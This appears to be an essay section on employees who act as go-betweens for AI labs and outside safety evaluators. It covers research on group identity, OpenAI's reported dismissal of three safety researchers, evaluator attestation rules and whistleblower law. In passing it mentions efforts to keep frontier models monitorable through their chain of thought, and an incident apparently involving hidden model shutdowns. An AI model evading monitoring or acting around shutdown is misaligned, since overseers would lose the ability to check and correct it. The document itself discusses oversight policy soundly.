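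These staff also know what an outsider has failed to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says of employee interviews that "they tell you what you're missing" (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Researchers use the term "boundary spanner" for someone whose job is to deal with another group on behalf of their own. Both sides have some reason to doubt this person's loyalty. The lab's developers may wonder how much their colleague gives away when talking to METR every day. METR's staff know that the lab pays this person, who may also be choosing which documents METR gets.

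### Attachment to the team and to the whole

Richter, West and colleagues (2006) suggest in *Boundary spanners' identification, intergroup contact and effective intergroup relations* that it could be a mistake to give this job to someone with no strong attachment to any team. They studied 53 work groups in five health care organisations, measuring how strongly each group's boundary spanners identified with their own group and with the whole organisation, how much contact they had with other groups, and how harmonious and productive relations between the groups were.

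Richter and colleagues found that the link between boundary spanners' attachment to their own group and good relations with other groups depended on how strongly they also identified with the organisation, which fits the idea of a dual identity. The researchers found only limited support for the idea that frequency of contact with other groups made a similar difference. The link was strongest among boundary spanners who had frequent contact and identified strongly with the organisation.

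That last result depends on a combination of three things in only 53 groups. Splitting the groups in half by contact, and again by identification with the organisation, would leave about 13 in each quarter. The study also can't rule out that good relations came first and made people feel more attached to the organisation.

A bigger problem with applying this to AI labs is that the health care groups shared an employer. An OpenAI safety researcher who deals with OpenAI's product engineers is in much the same position, and identifying with OpenAI may well help. But a researcher who deals with METR has no common employer to identify with, and identifying strongly with OpenAI might even make the researcher more guarded.

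Dutch peacekeepers are a closer match in this respect because they had to deal with other organisations. For *From the outside in*, Ramarajan, Bezrukova and colleagues (2011) surveyed 833 of them. Those with more contact across organisational boundaries reported more trouble with outsiders, including problems over work and cultural differences, and this trouble had bad effects on the peacekeepers themselves. People who rarely meet outsiders have fewer chances to quarrel with them, so this doesn't show that contact made relations worse overall. But it does suggest that a lab shouldn't treat liaison work as a pleasant extra for someone who already has a full-time job.

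### Judging one of our own

Liaison staff can also get into trouble with their own side. In *The "Black Sheep Effect"*, José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens (1988) had Belgian students judge likeable and unlikeable Belgians and North Africans. The students rated likeable Belgians above likeable North Africans, but unlikeable Belgians below unlikeable North Africans. In a second experiment, this harshness appeared only when the behaviour was relevant to the participants' identity as a group. The researchers favoured the explanation that a bad member, unlike a bad outsider, reflects on the rest of the group.

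People at an AI lab take pride in being trusted with secrets, so keeping them may matter to their identity as a group. If so, the black sheep effect would lead them to judge a colleague who seemed to have overshared with METR more harshly than they would judge METR for asking. But they also have an ordinary reason to be stricter with the colleague, who signed a confidentiality agreement and knows far more secrets than METR does, so a severe punishment is only weak evidence of the effect.

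People usually accept criticism of their group more readily from a member than from an outsider, but Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2005), in *Keeping It In-House*, found that people resent a member's criticism more when the member voices it to outsiders. An employee who tells an evaluator that a safeguard is weak is criticizing the group to an outsider, though colleagues could be more forgiving if they know the employee is following instructions. A manager who asks someone to speak frankly to evaluators should therefore tell the rest of the team.

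### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) says they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak had also worked at Anthropic, Wang had been a team leader at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Such careers are useful for staff who connect a lab with its evaluators,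 but a suspicious colleague might see them as a sign of divided loyalty.

OpenAI said on the day of the report that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. A week later, it added that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes OpenAI as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but didn't disclose the specific reasons. An employer may have good grounds for withholding them, such as the privacy of former staff, a possible lawsuit, or the secrecy of the material itself. OpenAI's general position is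 also reasonable, because a lab can't protect information that would help competitors or attackers if each employee decides alone, even with good motives, what outsiders may see.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. They describe the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and say OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work. They say that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood, and that close communication with the investigators was essential to building trust. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.

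Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep frontier models monitorable, so that people can still check what they are doing, for instance by reading their chain of thought. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

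Wang's case seems to be about something else. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, the company gave her access for recruiting, and IT didn't remove it when she asked them to after she no longer needed it. She says the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

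All three also deny being the source for a September 1 article in The Information about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra models, and they say the article undermined their work.

Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones before firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). It found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app, were set to delete automatically. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face hack for METR. All three fired researchers deny passing confidential OpenAI material to any outsider.

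Using disappearing messages is poor evidence of guilt or innocence. Someone leaking secrets might use them, but so might someone careful about security, as many people in this field are. Deleting the messages also destroys the record that could have cleared an innocent sender. Whatever happened in this case, an employee who talks to evaluators is safer using a channel that keeps a record and that both organisations have approved.

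| Undisputed | Disputed | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fired all three | Whether they broke its rules on information | Which rules, and which documents or messages |
| Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation | Whether those rules were clear at the time | What the deleted messages contained |
| Korbak and Balesni both worked on the investigation | Whether confidential information reached outsiders | Whether OpenAI has punished similar breaches by other staff |
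| The three publicly contested the dismissals | Whether their safety work was the real reason | Whether the evidence is equally strong against all three |

Some of these disputes may have arisen without anyone lying. Balesni could have removed everything he thought was confidential from a document, and an investigator could honestly have concluded that some remained. The rules could also have been clear about documents in general but not about an investigation by outsiders that nobody had planned for.

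Research on group identity can't settle who was right. The black sheep effect predicts that colleagues will be harsh towards a member they believe to be disloyal, whether or not the belief is true. People who identify strongly with the wider field of AI safety might share too much with friends at an evaluator, or suspicious managers might wrongly assume that they had. Better evidence would be the written policies in force last summer, any surviving messages, and a comparison with other employees who broke the same rules but didn't work with evaluators.

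In a letter dated October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who talked to safety groups. They set a deadline of November 13. They also called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a description that doesn't fit very well, since the researchers mainly defend their contacts with outsiders as ordinary work and do not claim to have reported wrongdoing. This matters legally because whistleblower laws don't usually protect people for routine work.

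Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. No published survey shows how many of OpenAI's staff took it that way, and the three have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. But even a justified dismissal can frighten people who don't know the reason for it. Engineers who know that a colleague was dismissed for forwarding a particular type of document can avoid forwarding such documents, but if they know only that the colleague worked with METR, they may avoid METR altogether.

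The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify limiting evaluators' access. The November agreements fell short of Altman's promise, but the order of events doesn't show that the dismissals were the cause. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

### What evaluators may repeat

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI lists employee discussions and attestation among its general protocols for embedded assessments, so other evaluators may work under a similar rule.

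Suppose an engineer tells Apollo over coffee that a manager learned of the hidden shutdowns a month before the release. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for proof in a dated bug report or meeting note. If both fail, Apollo has to leave the claim out, though it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant.

The rule protects against mistakes. The engineer may have confused two incidents or repeated a rumour, and readers can't question an unnamed source. The engineer may also have mentioned a trade secret without thinking. Attestation has an advantage over an ordinary interview because it puts the company on record. If OpenAI attests that no manager knew and a document later shows that one did, readers can hold OpenAI, rather than an engineer who misremembered, responsible for the false statement.

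The request itself is the main threat to candour. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that a manager knew, OpenAI learns that somebody told Apollo. If only three people knew and Apollo had met one of them that week, OpenAI could easily guess the source. Engineers who realise this may volunteer less information, especially after October.

Attestation could also bias a report even if everything in it is true. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten true and relevant things, five flattering to OpenAI and five unflattering, and Apollo can't prove any of them from documents. If OpenAI attests to all the flattering ones and two of the unflattering ones, the report will contain five flattering points and only two unflattering ones. Apollo's right to disclose the three refusals helps only if it can say enough about them for readers to guess that the missing points were unflattering. A refusal isn't an admission,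 though, because OpenAI might also decline when it can't find out whether a remark is true.

The harm is smaller if evaluators can find written proof, which depends partly on their access terms. Employees often discuss problems in informal messages long before anyone writes a report, but Von Arx complains that none of OpenAI's assessors can see its internal Slack, where such messages might be. She also thinks only two of the four groups are really allowed to talk to employees. A conversation can still give Apollo a useful lead if it points to something Apollo is allowed to see.

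A second restriction affects who talks to Apollo. According to NPR, OpenAI approves some employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can ask to speak to employees who haven't been approved, and OpenAI says there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally.

The list gives approved employees some protection because it amounts to written permission to talk, which is close to what Korbak says he thought his job gave him. But under the same rule, an employee with a complaint that managers don't want to hear can't talk privately with Apollo, so the people best placed to correct a company's account of itself are the least likely to come forward.

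### Four ways to protect the people in between

Written rules would address the dispute over the dismissals most directly, and Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for them. Useful rules would set out what staff may share freely, what they may share only with approval, and what they may never share, and would name the person who can give approval. In the shutdown case, staff might be free to share the 200 transcripts but never the details of how OpenAI trained the model. Under such rules, employees could point to written approval for what they had shared. Investigations produce surprises, so the rules would also need a deadline for answering new requests. Without one, a company could in effect refuse a request by leaving it unanswered. A company could also draw the categories so tightly that an evaluator learns little.

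Naming a liaison gives evaluators a contact who knows where things are and gives that person time to do the work properly. Transluce has such a contact at OpenAI. It can take disagreements over access or redactions past this person to executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee if that fails. The liaison can therefore pass a dispute up instead of taking a side. However, a single liaison can become a bottleneck, and an official role does not guarantee safety, since Korbak had one. A liaison would be better protected if someone other than the managers of the model under review decided their pay and promotion.

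Private interviews can get around the bottleneck, but if an evaluator interviews only the engineer who complained, anyone who sees the calendar can identify the source. To prevent this, the evaluator can hold interviews of equal length with all twelve people who worked on the logging program and send its requests for attestation together at the end. The content of the complaint may still narrow the suspects to two or three. The company must also agree not to ask the twelve what they said, and the evaluator needs time for eleven interviews that might teach it nothing new.

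California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for giving information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

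If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A warning to executives that a company isn't properly monitoring its newest models could count as a protected report if the danger is serious enough. According to Casar's letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees gave such a warning months before the Hugging Face breach, and executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

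But SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell, so it protects an engineer for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general but not for telling METR. Most of what liaison staff do also falls well short of the act's threshold. Explaining why a logging program crashed helps an evaluator, but it doesn't reveal a specific danger to the public. The engineer who maintains the program may not be covered at all, since assessing risk isn't their job.

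OpenAI's rules are broader in some ways. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company promises to protect employees from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith through its channels, and it has run an anonymous line for this since 2024. But OpenAI decides how to apply these rules, and they too cover people who raise a problem, not people who answer an evaluator's questions.

| Remedy | Whom it helps most | What it leaves open |
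|---|---|---|
| Written rules on sharing | Staff who want to cooperate but fear crossing a line | Anything the rules didn't foresee |
| Named liaison staff | Evaluators who need documents and explanations quickly | Whether the liaison can be frank about their own managers |
| Private interviews | Staff whose account differs from the company's | Claims that only two or three people could have made |
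| SB 53 | Safety staff who report a grave danger to the authorities or internally | Routine answers, and anything said to an outside evaluator |

The contract between a lab and an evaluator could give these employees some protection. The lab could promise not to penalise them for answering questions within the written rules, and let the evaluator report publicly if it believed the lab had broken that promise. The promise would have to remain in force after the assessment ended. METR published its report on the Hugging Face hack in late August, and the news that OpenAI had fired METR's technical contact came about a month later.
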